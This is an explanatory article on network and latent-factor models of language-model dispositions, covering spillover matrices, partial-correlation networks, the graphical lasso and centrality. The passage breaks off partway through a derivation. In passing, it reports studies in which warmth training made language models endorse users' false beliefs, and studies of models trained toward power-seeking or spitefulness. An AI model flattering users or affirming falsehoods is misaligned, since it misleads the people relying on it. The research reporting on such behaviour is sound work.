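# Network models of language-model dispositions, and whether they predict where an intervention spreads

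## What is a network model of a language model's dispositions?

A network model of a language model's dispositions is a statistical description of how the language model's behavioural tendencies relate to one another. Each tendency, such as sycophancy, caution or power-seeking, is a point in the network, and a line joins two points when the tendencies seem to be related even after accounting for the other tendencies in the network. Psychologists developed the approach to study human intelligence and mental disorders. It appeals to people who build language models because a correct network would let them predict what else will change when they change one tendency.

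Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, trained five language models to sound warmer, using friendlier rewrites of ordinary chatbot replies. The rewrites were meant to preserve the content of each reply, but the warmer versions endorsed users' false beliefs more often, a behavior researchers call sycophancy. Standard tests would not have revealed this change. The warm versions did about as well as the originals on broad knowledge and mathematical reasoning (though the smallest model scored lower on the knowledge test), and they refused harmful requests about as often.

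The developer could not realistically have checked every behaviour beforehand, because the list of behaviours a language model might show has no obvious end. In hindsight, sycophancy seems the natural one to check, since people also soften the truth to stay on good terms. But it is hard to see how anyone could have predicted from the notion of warmth that agreement with falsehoods would increase while refusals stayed the same. As Ibrahim and colleagues point out, developers who treat a persona as a separate training goal implicitly assume that style can change by itself. To know what to check, they need some account of which behaviours change together, and why.

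### Dispositions, interventions and spillover

A disposition is a language model's tendency to behave in a certain way across many situations. Researchers more often call it a "propensity", a "trait" or simply "behaviour". *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) notes that the European Union's AI Code of Practice is among the documents that recommend considering propensities to explain and predict what AI systems do.

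Dispositions differ from capabilities, such as skill at arithmetic, in that more is not always better. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, give the example of a choice between 10 dollars for certain, a 50% chance of 30 dollars and a 1% chance of 500 dollars. The 50% chance pays the most on average (15 dollars, against 10 and 5). A system that is too willing to take risks chooses the 1% chance, and one that is too cautious takes the certain 10 dollars, though both may be able to calculate these averages.

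Researchers measure a disposition by asking the language model many questions and grading its answers. In *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026) wrote at least 100 test questions for each of 24 dispositions and had a second language model score the relevant answers from 0 to 100 against a rubric.

An intervention is a deliberate change to one disposition. Spillover is the change that follows in a disposition the intervention did not target. In symbols, the spillover from disposition A to disposition B is

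$$S(A \to B) = \text{score}_B(\text{after the intervention on } A) - \text{score}_B(\text{before it}).$$

Hunter and colleagues first stretch the ends of the scale, so that a shift from 1 to 3 is not treated as negligible next to one from 50 to 60. They then divide the shift by the spread of B's scores to make different dispositions comparable. Doing this for every pair produces a spillover matrix, a table whose rows are the dispositions changed and whose columns are the dispositions measured. With 24 dispositions, the table has 552 cells of spillover, plus a diagonal that records how well each intervention worked on its own target. The table need not be symmetrical. Making a language model warmer might raise its sycophancy even if making it more sycophantic did not affect its warmth.

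Developers have several ways of intervening:

- A system prompt is a standing instruction, ahead of the conversation, that tells the language model how to behave.
- Examples in the prompt (in-context learning) show it a few answers with the desired disposition, eight of them in the experiments of Hunter and colleagues, and leave its parameters, the numbers it learned in training, untouched.
- Supervised fine-tuning alters those parameters by training the language model further on sample answers.
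- Reinforcement learning lets the language model write its own answers, scores them, and adjusts the parameters so that high-scoring answers become more likely.
- Activation steering adds a direction to the language model's activations, the internal numbers it computes while it writes, in order to strengthen or weaken a behaviour.

### A hidden cause, or causes among the dispositions

Suppose a researcher measures many language models, or many versions of one, and finds that the warmer ones tend to be more sycophantic. Two quite different explanations could account for this correlation.

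One possible explanation for why several dispositions occur together is a latent factor, an unobserved variable that causes them all. For example, eagerness to please can make a language model warm, too quick to agree and hesitant to criticise, even if none of these dispositions affects the others. *A network theory of mental disorders* (Borsboom, 2017) gives the example of a lung tumour that makes a person cough up blood, feel chest pain and run short of breath. Killing the tumour relieves all three symptoms because the tumour caused them. Cough medicine would presumably not relieve the breathlessness.

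If the hidden cause alone explains why the dispositions correlate, they should no longer correlate among cases with the same amount of that cause. Psychologists call this local independence, a strong assumption that standard factor models make.

(The word "latent" has a second use that invites confusion. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues treat each single propensity as a latent quantity, one that shows itself only through answers to test questions. A latent factor in the sense used here sits a level higher, behind several dispositions at once.)

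Alternatively, the dispositions may affect one another directly. Warmth, for example, might itself make sycophancy more likely, without a common cause behind both. This is plausible because a language model writes one word at a time, each depending on the words before it, so a reply that opens by validating the user's feelings may be less likely to go on to contradict the user. A network model represents each disposition as a node and the estimated link between two dispositions as an edge.

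*Comorbidity* (Cramer, Waldorp and colleagues, 2010), which brought networks into the study of mental disorders, calls a relation "direct" if it is real and does not merely reflect a shared cause. A direct relation may still involve many intermediate steps. For Borsboom, two symptoms are causally connected if intervening to change the state of one would change the probabilities for the other. An edge in an estimated network is only a pattern in data that may or may not correspond to such a connection, and much of the trouble in this field comes from the difference between estimated edges and causal connections.

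### Origins in psychology

Network models of this kind began with research on intelligence. People who do well on one cognitive test tend to do well on the others, and for a century many psychologists have attributed this to a single underlying quantity, the general factor *g*. In *A Dynamical Model of General Intelligence* (2006), van der Maas, Dolan and colleagues asked whether the pattern could arise without one. They compared the mind to a lake. A survey of lakes might well find that those with good water also have more kinds of fish and plants, and a factor analysis would produce a general factor of lake quality. But biologists can also explain the pattern by the effects that the parts of an ecosystem have on each other.

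Their proposal for the mind was mutualism: abilities help one another to grow. Better short-term memory helps a child develop better strategies, and better strategies make more efficient use of the memory. Borrowing from population biology, they let each ability $x_i$ change over time according to

$$\frac{dx_i}{dt} = a_i x_i\left(1 - \frac{x_i}{K_i}\right) + a_i \sum_{j \neq i} \frac{M_{ij}\, x_j x_i}{K_i}.$$

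Here $a_i$ is a growth rate, $K_i$ is the level ability $i$ would reach on its own, and $M_{ij}$ is how much ability $j$ helps ability $i$. Ability $i$ stops growing when $x_i = K_i + \sum_{j \neq i} M_{ij} x_j$, which is its own limit plus the help it gets from the other abilities.

The bonus is enough to produce correlations. If two abilities have unrelated limits that vary equally from person to person, and each ability helps the other with a weight of $M = 0.3$, the correlation between the fully developed abilities is $2M/(1+M^2)$, or about 0.55. A factor analyst would find a respectable common factor, even though no single quantity underlies both abilities. Van der Maas and colleagues thus show that a factor can be statistically solid without being a real quantity such as processing speed or brain size, though this does not refute *g*.

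Cramer and colleagues applied the argument to psychiatry, where roughly 45% of people who meet the criteria for one mental disorder also receive another diagnosis. The usual explanation was a correlation between two hidden disorders, each causing its own symptoms. They thought this implausible for symptoms as ordinary as insomnia and fatigue. Lack of sleep itself makes people tired, so a hidden depression isn't needed to explain the link. Tiredness in turn makes it hard to concentrate, and poor concentration can lead to worry and feelings of inferiority, which keep the person awake the next night. Standard latent-variable models cannot represent such a loop. On this view, the symptoms are parts of the disorder rather than measurements of it.

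Borsboom later turned the approach into a general theory. When the connections among symptoms are strong enough, the symptoms keep each other going after the event that set them off has passed, and that self-sustaining state is the disorder. Treatment can change a symptom, remove an outside trigger, or weaken a connection, as when therapy teaches a patient to have a frightening thought without withdrawing from other people.

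The evidence that the connections are causal was not very good. Borsboom cites how clinicians and patients describe symptoms, studies of momentary moods, and the many pairs of symptoms that remain associated after controlling for all the others, though he grants that this last kind of evidence is indirect. A critical assessment, *The Network Theory of Psychiatric Disorders*, objects that the causal interpretation relies on intuition, which may not be a reliable test of causality. The objection is fair. We hardly need an experiment to show that insomnia causes fatigue, but most edges in a large symptom network are far less obvious, and psychiatrists cannot test them by inducing symptoms such as paranoia in patients.

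### From patients to language models

A researcher can do this with a language model by copying it, raising one disposition in the copy and measuring all the others, then starting again from the same original. Hunter and colleagues did so in 240 separate runs, raising each of their 24 dispositions by several methods in three language models. Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, built a similar table, which they call a cross-effect matrix, from about 128,000 pieces of generated text for each of three language models, with every piece graded on 67 behaviours. No clinical trial comes close to this scale. Psychologists had to defend the causal claim with plausibility arguments, but researchers can check it for language models in a table of results.

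The theory transfers fairly smoothly to language models, at least in principle. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025), a group that includes Borsboom, translated it nearly term by term in *Emergence of Psychopathological Computations in Large Language Models*. Their nodes are features inside the language model that correspond to symptoms such as guilt or risk-seeking. A link is the influence of one feature on another from one reply to the next, and prompts and activation steering take the place of adverse life events. When they steered one feature, others became active too, and many stayed active after the steering stopped.

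The researchers had to build the feedback loop themselves. The language model answered the same 30 questions 50 times, and for each question it saw its previous answers to the other 29. A bad night still affects a patient the next morning, but a language model needs something, usually its own earlier text, to carry the effects of one reply into the next. So the feedback central to the psychiatric theory may not have a counterpart in ordinary use of a language model.

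Measurement is also less reliable in language models than in people. Psychological tests assume that a trait is reasonably stable. In *Large language model psychometrics*, a review of psychological testing applied to language models, Ye, Jin and colleagues (2025) warn that models' sensitivity to prompt wording and context strains this assumption. They also ask whether a construct taken from people means the same thing in a machine. "Narcissism" in a language model is a pattern in its answers, and it may not correlate with the same traits as narcissism in humans.

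Training can also add a new edge to a language model's network, whereas therapy changes connections slowly, if at all. In *Behavioral Couplings* (2026), researchers gave language models extra training meant to link an untargeted behaviour to a targeted one. Afterwards, system prompts that asked only for the targeted behaviour also produced the other in about 56%, 47% and 45% of responses for the three pairings tested, compared with zero without the extra training. This is about as close as anyone has come to adding an edge deliberately, although the training may instead have created a common source for both behaviours, which would be a small latent factor. Either way, fine-tuning can change the network's structure as well as the strength of individual behaviours, so a network estimated before the training may not describe the model afterwards.

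### Two predictions

If the network model is right, a developer could use its edges to predict where a change will spread. For example, if warmth has a strong edge to sycophancy and none to risk-taking, an intervention on warmth should change sycophancy more than risk-taking, and any effect on risk-taking should come through other dispositions. *Mental disorders as networks of problems* (Fried, van Borkulo and colleagues, 2016) explains that networks estimated from one-off measurements have edges without a direction. Such a network therefore cannot show whether warmth drives sycophancy or the other way round.

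The other claim is that changes to central nodes spread furthest. Centrality measures how connected a node is. In psychiatry, it quickly became the most studied feature of symptom networks because a well-connected symptom looks like the best one to treat. Fried and colleagues reviewed the idea favourably but had doubts about some cases. In a network of substance-abuse symptoms, one of the most central was the drug's interference with the person's life. This symptom probably has many connections because it comes late and results from all the others, so treating it might help very little. Researchers could test the claim in a language model by changing central and peripheral dispositions by similar amounts and measuring how much the other dispositions change.

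## How is such a network estimated, and what do its edges and centrality scores measure?

Both predictions depend on numbers that researchers calculate from a table of scores. Each column is a disposition and each row is a case, which in psychology usually means a person. Researchers typically compute correlations between the columns, turn these into edges, drop the weakest edges and score each node's centrality from the edges it has left. It is less obvious what a case should be for a language model, and the choice changes what the edges mean.

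### From scores to edges

In an invented example, a researcher scores many cases on warmth, sycophancy and risk-taking. Warmth correlates 0.6 with sycophancy, sycophancy correlates 0.5 with risk-taking, and warmth correlates 0.3 with risk-taking. The network doesn't need a line between warmth and risk-taking, because 0.3 is exactly 0.6 × 0.5, the correlation we should expect if the two were connected only through sycophancy.

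A partial correlation separates the two situations. It is the correlation between two variables that remains after holding all the other measured variables constant. The calculation starts from the covariance matrix Σ, which lists how much each pair of dispositions varies together. If the researcher first rescales every column to a standard deviation of 1, the covariances are simply the correlations. The next step is to invert this matrix, which gives the precision matrix K:

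$$\Sigma = \begin{bmatrix} 1 & 0.6 & 0.3 \\ 0.6 & 1 & 0.5 \\ 0.3 & 0.5 & 1 \end{bmatrix}, \qquad K = \Sigma^{-1} = \begin{bmatrix} 1.563 & -0.938 & 0 \\ -0.938 & 1.896 & -0.667 \\ 0 & -0.667 & 1.333 \end{bmatrix}.$$

The partial correlation between dispositions $i$ and $j$ is then

$$\rho_{ij} = -\frac{k_{ij}}{\sqrt{k_{ii}\,k_{jj}}}.$$

For warmth and sycophancy, this is 0.938 divided by the square root of 1.563 × 1.896, or 0.54. For sycophancy and risk-taking, it is 0.42. For warmth and risk-taking, the numerator is zero, so the network has no edge between them.

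*A Tutorial on Regularized Partial Correlation Networks* (Epskamp and Fried, 2016) describes a second way to calculate the same partial correlations, which makes their meaning easier to see. If we predict warmth from the other two dispositions in an ordinary regression, sycophancy has a coefficient of 0.6 and risk-taking has a coefficient of zero. Once we know how sycophantic a case is, knowing its risk-taking doesn't help us predict its warmth. If we predict sycophancy instead, warmth has a coefficient of 0.49. The partial correlation is the square root of 0.6 × 0.49, which is 0.54 again. An edge therefore measures how well two dispositions predict each other when all the other scores are already known.

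Everything depends on which other scores those are. If the researcher had never measured sycophancy, warmth and risk-taking would have an edge of 0.3.

Statisticians call a network of partial correlations among continuous variables a Gaussian graphical model because it assumes that the scores follow a normal distribution, with straight-line relationships between them. Scores for language models often violate this assumption because many answers are graded at the very top or bottom of the scale. Epskamp and Fried suggest transforming skewed scores before estimating the network, and they recommend correlations designed for ordered categories when answers fall into only a few of them.

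### Why small edges vanish

A sample never reproduces the true correlations exactly. If the correlation of 0.3 between warmth and risk-taking came out as 0.27 by chance, their partial correlation would be −0.04, and the network would show a weak negative edge where none exists. The 24 dispositions that Hunter and colleagues measured have 276 possible edges, so a network without some filter would contain many such false edges.

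The usual filter is the graphical lasso. Given the sample covariance matrix $S$, it searches for the precision matrix $K$ that maximises

$$\log\det K - \operatorname{trace}(SK) - \lambda \sum_{i \neq j} |k_{ij}|.$$

The first two terms measure how well the network fits the data. The last is a penalty that grows with the total size of the edges, and $\lambda$ sets its strength. The penalty keeps an edge at exactly zero unless, without that edge, the correlation implied by the network would differ from the observed one by more than $\lambda$. In the unlucky sample with $\lambda = 0.1$, the fitted network without an edge between warmth and risk-taking implies a correlation of 0.20 between them. The observed correlation is 0.27, and because the gap of 0.07 is less than 0.1, the penalty removes the false edge. It also shrinks the true edges, from 0.56 and 0.44 in this sample to 0.47 and 0.35.

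Choosing $\lambda$ matters a great deal, since at 0.6 (the largest correlation in the example) no edges would remain at all. Researchers typically estimate about a hundred networks with different values and keep the one with the lowest extended Bayesian information criterion:

$$\text{EBIC} = -2L + E\log N + 4\gamma E\log P.$$

Here $L$ is the log-likelihood, a measure of fit, $E$ is the number of edges, $N$ the number of cases and $P$ the number of nodes. The researcher chooses $\gamma$, usually between 0 and 0.5, and higher values favour fewer edges. If we ignore the shrinkage and set $\gamma$ to 0.5 in a network of three nodes, an edge needs a partial correlation of about 0.26 to improve the score with 100 cases. With 1,000 cases, 0.10 is enough. A real edge can therefore be missing from a small study and present in a larger one.

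Epskamp and Fried tried the procedure on simulated data for 100 people, with eight variables joined in a ring. Setting $\gamma$ to 0 produced a network with three weak false edges, while 0.25 and 0.5 both recovered the ring. In real data on 20 symptoms of post-traumatic stress in 221 people, the three settings gave 105, 95 and 87 of 190 possible edges. The true network is unknown for these data, so nobody knows which estimate is closest to it.

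They also warn that a missing edge is not evidence that two variables are unrelated. The lasso keeps out false edges but also drops some true ones, and it can't distinguish an absent relationship from noisy data. The lack of an edge between warmth and risk-taking therefore doesn't justify a developer's skipping the tests for risk-taking.

### Yes-or-no answers

Many tests of language models record only whether a behaviour occurred. For such data the usual network is the Ising model, which physicists developed to describe magnets made of many small parts that each point up or down. Each disposition $x_i$ is 1 if the behaviour is present and 0 if it is absent, and the probability of a whole pattern of behaviours is

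$$P(x) = \frac{1}{Z}\exp\Big(\sum_i h_i x_i + \sum_{i<j} J_{ij}\,x_i x_j\Big).$$

The threshold $h_i$ is how readily behaviour $i$ appears on its own. The coupling $J_{ij}$ is the edge between behaviours $i$ and $j$, and a positive value makes them more likely to appear together. The constant $Z$ makes the probabilities of all patterns add up to 1.

The log-odds that behaviour $i$ appears, given all the others, are its threshold $h_i$ plus its couplings to the behaviours that are present. If sycophancy has a threshold of −1 and a coupling of 1.5 with warmth, a case that is not warm is sycophantic with probability 0.27, and a warm one with probability 0.62.

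The number of thresholds and couplings grows quickly with the size of the network, from 55 for 10 nodes to 1,275 for 50 (Epskamp, Borsboom and Fried, 2016, *Estimating Psychological Networks and their Accuracy*). Researchers therefore use a lasso penalty here as well.

Turning graded answers into yes or no also loses information. *Inverse generalized spin models of answers to questionnaires* (Armanetti, Cecchetti and colleagues, 2026) fitted eleven sets of questionnaire data with versions of the Ising model that accept graded answers. The best version adds a second kind of coupling, for pairs of questions that tend to get extreme answers together, whether or not the answers agree. This coupling could be useful for language models if some of them favour the ends of a scale whatever the question, though the data came from people.

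### Centrality scores

After estimating the network, researchers rate its nodes with measures taken mostly from the study of social networks, where nodes are people and edges are friendships or other contacts.

- Strength is the sum of a node's edge weights, ignoring their signs. It descends from degree, the number of contacts a person has.
- Expected influence is the same sum with the signs kept. Friendship counts have no negative values, but one symptom or disposition can go with less of another, so psychologists needed a version in which positive and negative edges offset each other.
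- Closeness is 1 divided by the sum of a node's distances to all the others, where a strong edge counts as a short distance. In a social network it describes how quickly a person could get a message to everyone else.
- Betweenness counts how often a node lies on the shortest path between two others. It was meant for brokers and gatekeepers, people through whom others have to go.
- Bridge centrality counts only edges to nodes in a different group. It corresponds to the person who belongs to two social circles, and psychologists use it to look for symptoms that connect two disorders.

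For the three dispositions, with the distance between neighbours set to 1 divided by the edge weight, the scores are:

| Disposition | Strength | Expected influence | Closeness | Betweenness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warmth | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.17 | 0 |
| Sycophancy | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.24 | 1 |
| Risk-taking | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.15 | 0 |

Sycophancy is the most central node on every measure, as expected for the middle node in a chain of three. To calculate bridge centrality, the researcher must first decide how to group the nodes. If warmth and sycophancy form one group and risk-taking another, sycophancy has a bridge strength of 0.42 and warmth has none.

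In larger networks, the highest-ranked nodes can have similar strength scores. *"Dark Triad" Model Organisms of Misalignment* (2026) includes a graphical-lasso network of 19 personality and behavioural measures from 277 people, which kept 47 of 171 possible edges. The strongest node was a task in which people risk their winnings by pumping up a balloon (1.10), followed by psychopathy (1.04) and a measure of emotional empathy (1.01).

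Centrality scores come from social-network analysis, and using them in psychology raises some problems. Epskamp, Borsboom and Fried point out that a sociologist generally observes who is friends with whom, whereas a psychologist estimates every edge, so errors in the edges carry over into the centrality scores. Researchers can check how much by re-estimating the network on resampled cases. Closeness and betweenness also assume that something travels along the shortest path between nodes. Messages travel between friends, but a partial correlation describes how well one variable predicts another given the rest, and it isn't clear what would be travelling.

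Expected influence depends on the direction in which each trait is scored. If risk-taking is scored in reverse, as caution, its edge with sycophancy becomes −0.42, and the expected influence of sycophancy falls from 0.96 to 0.13, although the cases haven't changed. Sycophancy's strength remains 0.96. This matters particularly for language models, because whether a battery measures refusal or compliance, caution or boldness, often depends only on how someone wrote the grading instructions. Researchers therefore need to justify and fix the direction of each scale before they compare expected influence.

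### What counts as a case

The same two variables can have opposite relationships in different tables. *The Gaussian Graphical Model in Cross-sectional and Time-series Data* (Epskamp, Waldorp and colleagues, 2016) illustrates this with typing. People make more mistakes when they type faster than usual, so a network estimated from a table of one person's typing sessions should have a positive edge between speed and errors. But fast typists tend to be practised and make fewer mistakes, so a network estimated from a table with one row per person should have a negative edge. Psychologists call the first a within-person network and the second a between-person network. Both are correct, but someone who wants to know what will happen if they tell a typist to hurry needs the within-person network.

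With language models there are more options, the most obvious being a table with one row per model. In *Pressure Reveals Character*, Petrova and Burden (2026) tested 24 models on 37 behaviours, such as resisting manipulation and accepting correction, and found that models that did well on one tended to do well on most others. A network estimated from such a table would show which dispositions go together across models. Much of that pattern may be due to differences between developers. All three Anthropic models finished in the top four and all three Mistral models at the bottom, presumably because a developer that trains carefully against one fault also trains against others. These correlations therefore don't show that changing one behaviour in one model would change the rest.

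A table with fewer rows than columns has a covariance matrix with no inverse, so the formula for partial correlations does not work without a penalty. A disposition also cannot have any edges if every case scores the same on it, and nearly all the language models handled some behaviours well, including requests for harmful content.

Answers also vary from run to run, and in a carelessly built table this variation can look like a difference between language models. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) checked for this by averaging 15 runs for each of 25 language models. The same five factors appeared in the answers as before, so run-to-run noise had not produced them.

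A second option is to give one language model many personas and treat each persona as a case. Shah, Mishra and Silpasuwanchai (2026), in *Too Nice to Tell the Truth*, did this with 275 characters in each of 13 small language models. In nine of them, the more agreeable characters were also more sycophantic. The correlation ranged from 0.87 in Llama 3.1 8B to −0.48 in GPT-OSS 20B.

Their published averages also make it possible to compare the 13 language models with one another, and the pattern changes. Average agreeableness and average sycophancy correlate at about 0.7 across the models, but this comes largely from Qwen 3 0.6B, Gemma 3 1B and Yi 6B Chat, which had the highest averages on both. Without these three, the correlation is about −0.1. Yet within each of the three, agreeable characters were *not* more sycophantic (correlations of 0.005, −0.20 and −0.29), while within most of the other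 ten they were. The comparison is rough, since average agreeableness here is how a language model rated the same 275 characters, but it shows the same problem as the typing example.

Personas add another difficulty, because language models are trained on a great deal of text about how traits go together in people. Hsu, Chou and Chen (2026), in *Tracing Psychometric Inference in Large Language Models*, gave language models the answers of 272 Taiwanese students on one psychological scale and had them predict the same students' answers on six others. The larger models reproduced the human correlations between scales but exaggerated them. A persona network may therefore reflect what a language model has learned about human personality more than the model's own tendencies. The default assistant can also differ a lot from the characters it plays. Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.36 for sycophancy with no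 persona and averaged 0.05 with one.

The choice of personas can also determine the result. Ranjan and Odegaard (2025), in *Psychological Imagination Networks Show Cross-Population Centrality and Clustering Alignment in Humans*, had six language models rate how vividly they imagined various scenes and sensations, and built graphical-lasso networks from the ratings. Human networks had clusters that matched the types of scene or sense, but most of the language-model networks were one undifferentiated cluster. The personas alone could explain this difference. Many came with an instruction such as having no mental imagery at all, or having extremely vivid imagery, which pushes every rating in the same direction and could therefore connect all the nodes. The researchers suspect a different cause, which may also be right: language models lack the bodily experience that organises human imagination.

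The rows can also be repeated runs of one language model under different settings, instead of personas. In *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026) varied the sampling randomness, random seed and system prompt wording to get about 54 rows for each of 11 language models. They compared what each language model reported about itself with what it then did in the same conversation. On an honesty task, the two correlated 0.67 on average, but −0.73 in Claude 3.7 Sonnet. An edge estimated this way can evidently be positive in most language models and negative in one of them.

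Hunter and colleagues used a third kind of row, altered copies of a single language model. In one analysis, they treated each successful intervention as a member of a population, which gave them 73 to 89 copies of each original. They ran a factor analysis on this table, but one could estimate a network from it in the same way. Its edges would show which dispositions shift together when developers alter a language model in many different ways, which is closer to what a developer wants to know than what the other tables show. However, the correlations would depend on which interventions somebody chose to include. If most of the copies had come from training on power-seeking, the network would mainly reflect that training data.

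Finally, the rows can be successive moments of one conversation, as in the 50 rounds of answers that Lee and colleagues collected. The edges then measure how dispositions rise and fall together over a short time. These rows violate the ordinary Gaussian graphical model's assumption that rows are independent. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) reports that language models often drift away from their assistant persona in long conversations about therapy or philosophy, but rarely in conversations about coding. Any two dispositions that drift during the same conversation will correlate, even if neither affects the other.

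Pooling data from several language models, each under many personas, is usually the worst choice. If $\Sigma_W$ is the covariance within language models and $\Omega$ the covariance between them, a table with one row drawn at random from each model gives a network based on $(\Sigma_W + \Omega)^{-1}$, which is neither the within-model network nor the between-model one. For example, if two dispositions correlate at 0.5 between language models and −0.5 within them, with the same variances at both levels, the covariances cancel and the pooled network has no edge between the two dispositions.

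The right table depends partly on the intervention. Epskamp, Waldorp and colleagues argue that the effects of a brief push, like telling someone to type faster this afternoon, should be studied with a within-person network. A lasting change in someone's average, like the result of years of typing practice, may be easier to predict from differences between people. By analogy, a network over prompts might suit a system prompt and one over altered copies might suit fine-tuning, but this guess needs testing.

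### Direction and time

Even from the right table, the edges of a Gaussian graphical model carry no direction. Three different causal arrangements would all produce exactly the correlations in the example. The table shows what each implies if a developer raises one disposition by one standard deviation:

| Causal arrangement | Raise warmth | Raise sycophancy | Raise risk-taking |
|---|---|---|---|
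| Warmth → sycophancy → risk-taking | Sycophancy +0.6, risk-taking +0.3 | Risk-taking +0.5 | No other change |
| Warmth ← sycophancy → risk-taking | No other change | Warmth +0.6, risk-taking +0.5 | No other change |
| Warmth ← sycophancy ← risk-taking | No other change | Warmth +0.6 | Sycophancy +0.5, warmth +0.3 |

The network is the same in all three rows, and we could not distinguish them with any amount of this kind of data. But a developer's plan to make a language model warmer would cause problems only in the case shown in the top row.

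An edge can also appear where there is no causal link. Suppose warmth and risk-taking both increase sycophancy, with correlations of 0.6 and 0.5 as before, but are unrelated to each other. Their own correlation is zero, but their partial correlation, controlling for sycophancy, is −0.43. This is because, among equally sycophantic cases, those with little warmth must be sycophantic for some other reason, often risk-taking. Epskamp, Waldorp and colleagues suggest treating an edge with an unexpected sign as a possible symptom of this.

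One way around the problem is to assume that influence is equally strong in both directions, as it is between neighbouring magnets in the original Ising model. This assumption looks doubtful for language models. When Hunter and colleagues used the spillover from disposition B to disposition A to predict the spillover from A to B, the rank correlation was 0.56 for reinforcement learning but only 0.18 for supervised fine-tuning. For instance, training for spitefulness shifted reasoning style far more than training for reasoning style shifted spitefulness. An undirected edge cannot represent this difference because it has only one weight.

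Directed networks have arrows, but inferring them from a single round of measurement requires strong assumptions. The usual one is that no chain of causes leads back to its start, which rules out the loops that first attracted psychiatrists to networks. Researchers can at least test the arrows on a language model. *Are the Values of LLMs Structurally Aligned with Humans?* (2025) describes a directed graph of a language model's values and a way to score it. The researchers change one value with a role prompt or by steering, then count how often the values downstream of it change and how often the others do.

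Measuring repeatedly helps more, because causes come before their effects. The simplest time-lagged network predicts all the scores at one moment from all the scores at the moment before:

$$y_t = B\,y_{t-1} + \varepsilon_t.$$

The entry of $B$ in row $i$ and column $j$ is the weight of the arrow from disposition $j$ to disposition $i$ one step later. The same inversion as before can be applied to the residuals, $\varepsilon_t$, to give an undirected network of the relationships within a single time step. The two networks can connect the same pair of variables with opposite signs. For example, in data from 88 people who answered questions several times a day, Epskamp, Waldorp and colleagues found that people felt more energetic while exercising and less energetic afterwards.

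The size of the step therefore matters, and for a language model the natural step is one reply. One step was enough for Lee and colleagues because, in their set-up, only the previous round of answers could affect the next. In an ordinary conversation, every earlier turn usually stays in the model's context, so something it wrote ten replies ago can directly affect the next reply, and a one-step network has no arrow for that effect.

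## How do the predictions of a network differ from those of latent factors?

Network and latent-factor models often make the same predictions about observational data. A factor that causes every disposition and a network in which dispositions cause one another can produce identical correlations, so a developer can't tell from a good fit which model is right. Their predictions can differ when somebody intervenes, depending on what the intervention changed.

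### One factor, six edges

Suppose a single latent factor, eagerness to please, influences warmth, sycophancy, flattery and reluctance to criticise. The usual factor model writes each disposition as

$$X_i = \lambda_i \eta + e_i.$$

Here $\eta$ is the factor, the loading $\lambda_i$ is how strongly the factor affects disposition $i$, and $e_i$ is whatever is specific to that disposition. In this model, no disposition affects any other. If every score has a standard deviation (SD) of 1 and all four loadings are 0.7, any two dispositions correlate at 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49.

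For $p$ dispositions that all correlate equally at $r$, the partial correlation between any two is

$$\rho = \frac{r}{1 + (p-2)\,r} = \frac{0.49}{1 + 2 \times 0.49} \approx 0.25.$$

The network therefore has all six possible edges, each with a weight of 0.25, although no disposition influences another. The correlations would vanish if the researcher could hold eagerness to please itself constant. But when estimating each edge, the researcher can hold constant only the other two dispositions, which are imperfect indicators of the factor, so part of the factor's influence remains and appears as an edge.

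This is true of any single factor. Waldorp and Marsman (2020), in *Relations between networks, regression, partial correlation, and latent variable model*, proved it by scaling the dispositions so that each specific part has a variance of 1. The covariance matrix and its inverse are then

$$\Sigma = \lambda\lambda^{\mathsf T} + I, \qquad K = I - \frac{\lambda\lambda^{\mathsf T}}{\lambda^{\mathsf T}\lambda + 1}.$$

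An off-diagonal entry of $K$ is zero only if one of the two dispositions has a loading of zero, which means that disposition doesn't measure the factor.

They were answering Forbes, Wright, Markon and Krueger, who had argued that partial correlations discard the variance that symptoms share, so that the edges of a large network consist mostly of error. If partial correlations discarded shared variance, a single factor would produce a network with no edges, and the proof shows that it does produce edges. But in a large network, those edges can still be hard to distinguish from error. With 24 dispositions instead of four, the same loadings of 0.7 give edges of only 0.04, and a researcher would need more than 2,000 cases to distinguish one of them from zero.

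In a smaller sample, the graphical lasso would delete many of these edges and leave a sparse network that looks like a set of specific connections. Kistermann, Marsman and colleagues (2026), in *Reconciling Latent Variables and Networks*, point out that the usual methods look for a sparse network, whereas a factor model implies missing edges only if it has several uncorrelated factors. Eight dispositions that depend on two uncorrelated factors, four on each, would form two fully connected clusters with no edges between them. So neither sparseness nor clustering in an estimated network is good evidence against latent factors.

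### Loadings and node strength

Centrality has a factor equivalent too. If the four loadings are 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5 instead of all being equal, the corresponding network gives these strengths:

| Disposition | Factor loading | Node strength |
|---|---|---|
| Warmth | 0.8 | 0.92 |
| Sycophancy | 0.7 | 0.74 |
| Flattery | 0.6 | 0.59 |
| Reluctance to criticise | 0.5 | 0.47 |

Node strength and factor loading always rank the dispositions in the same order when one factor lies behind three or more dispositions and all the loadings are positive. Each edge is then a product $m_i m_j$, where $m_i$ rises with the loading of disposition $i$. The strength of node $i$ is $m_i(M - m_i)$, where $M$ is the sum of all the $m$'s, so a node with a larger $m_i$ always has a larger strength. Christensen and Golino used this correspondence to define a statistic called the network loading, which Kistermann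 and colleagues describe as the network equivalent of a factor loading.

This is a problem for interventions that target central nodes. Warmth is the most central disposition in the table because it is the best indicator of eagerness to please. If the factor model is true, changing warmth alone would have no effect on the other three dispositions.

### The same equivalence for yes-or-no behaviours

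*An Introduction to Network Psychometrics* (Marsman, Borsboom and colleagues, 2018) established the corresponding result for the Ising model. The equivalent factor model comes from item response theory, which psychologists developed for tests with right and wrong answers. In these models, a person's latent ability sets the probability that they answer each question correctly, and the answers are independent once we know the ability.

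The simplest case is a network in which every pair of behaviours has the same positive coupling $J$. If $x_+$ is the number of behaviours present, the couplings contribute $J(x_+^2 - x_+)/2$ to the exponent in the Ising formula. The squared term is what ties the behaviours together, and an integral that the mathematician Mark Kac applied to magnets removes it:

$$e^{J x_+^2/2} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{\pi}} \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} e^{\sqrt{2J}\,x_+\theta}\; e^{-\theta^2}\, d\theta.$$

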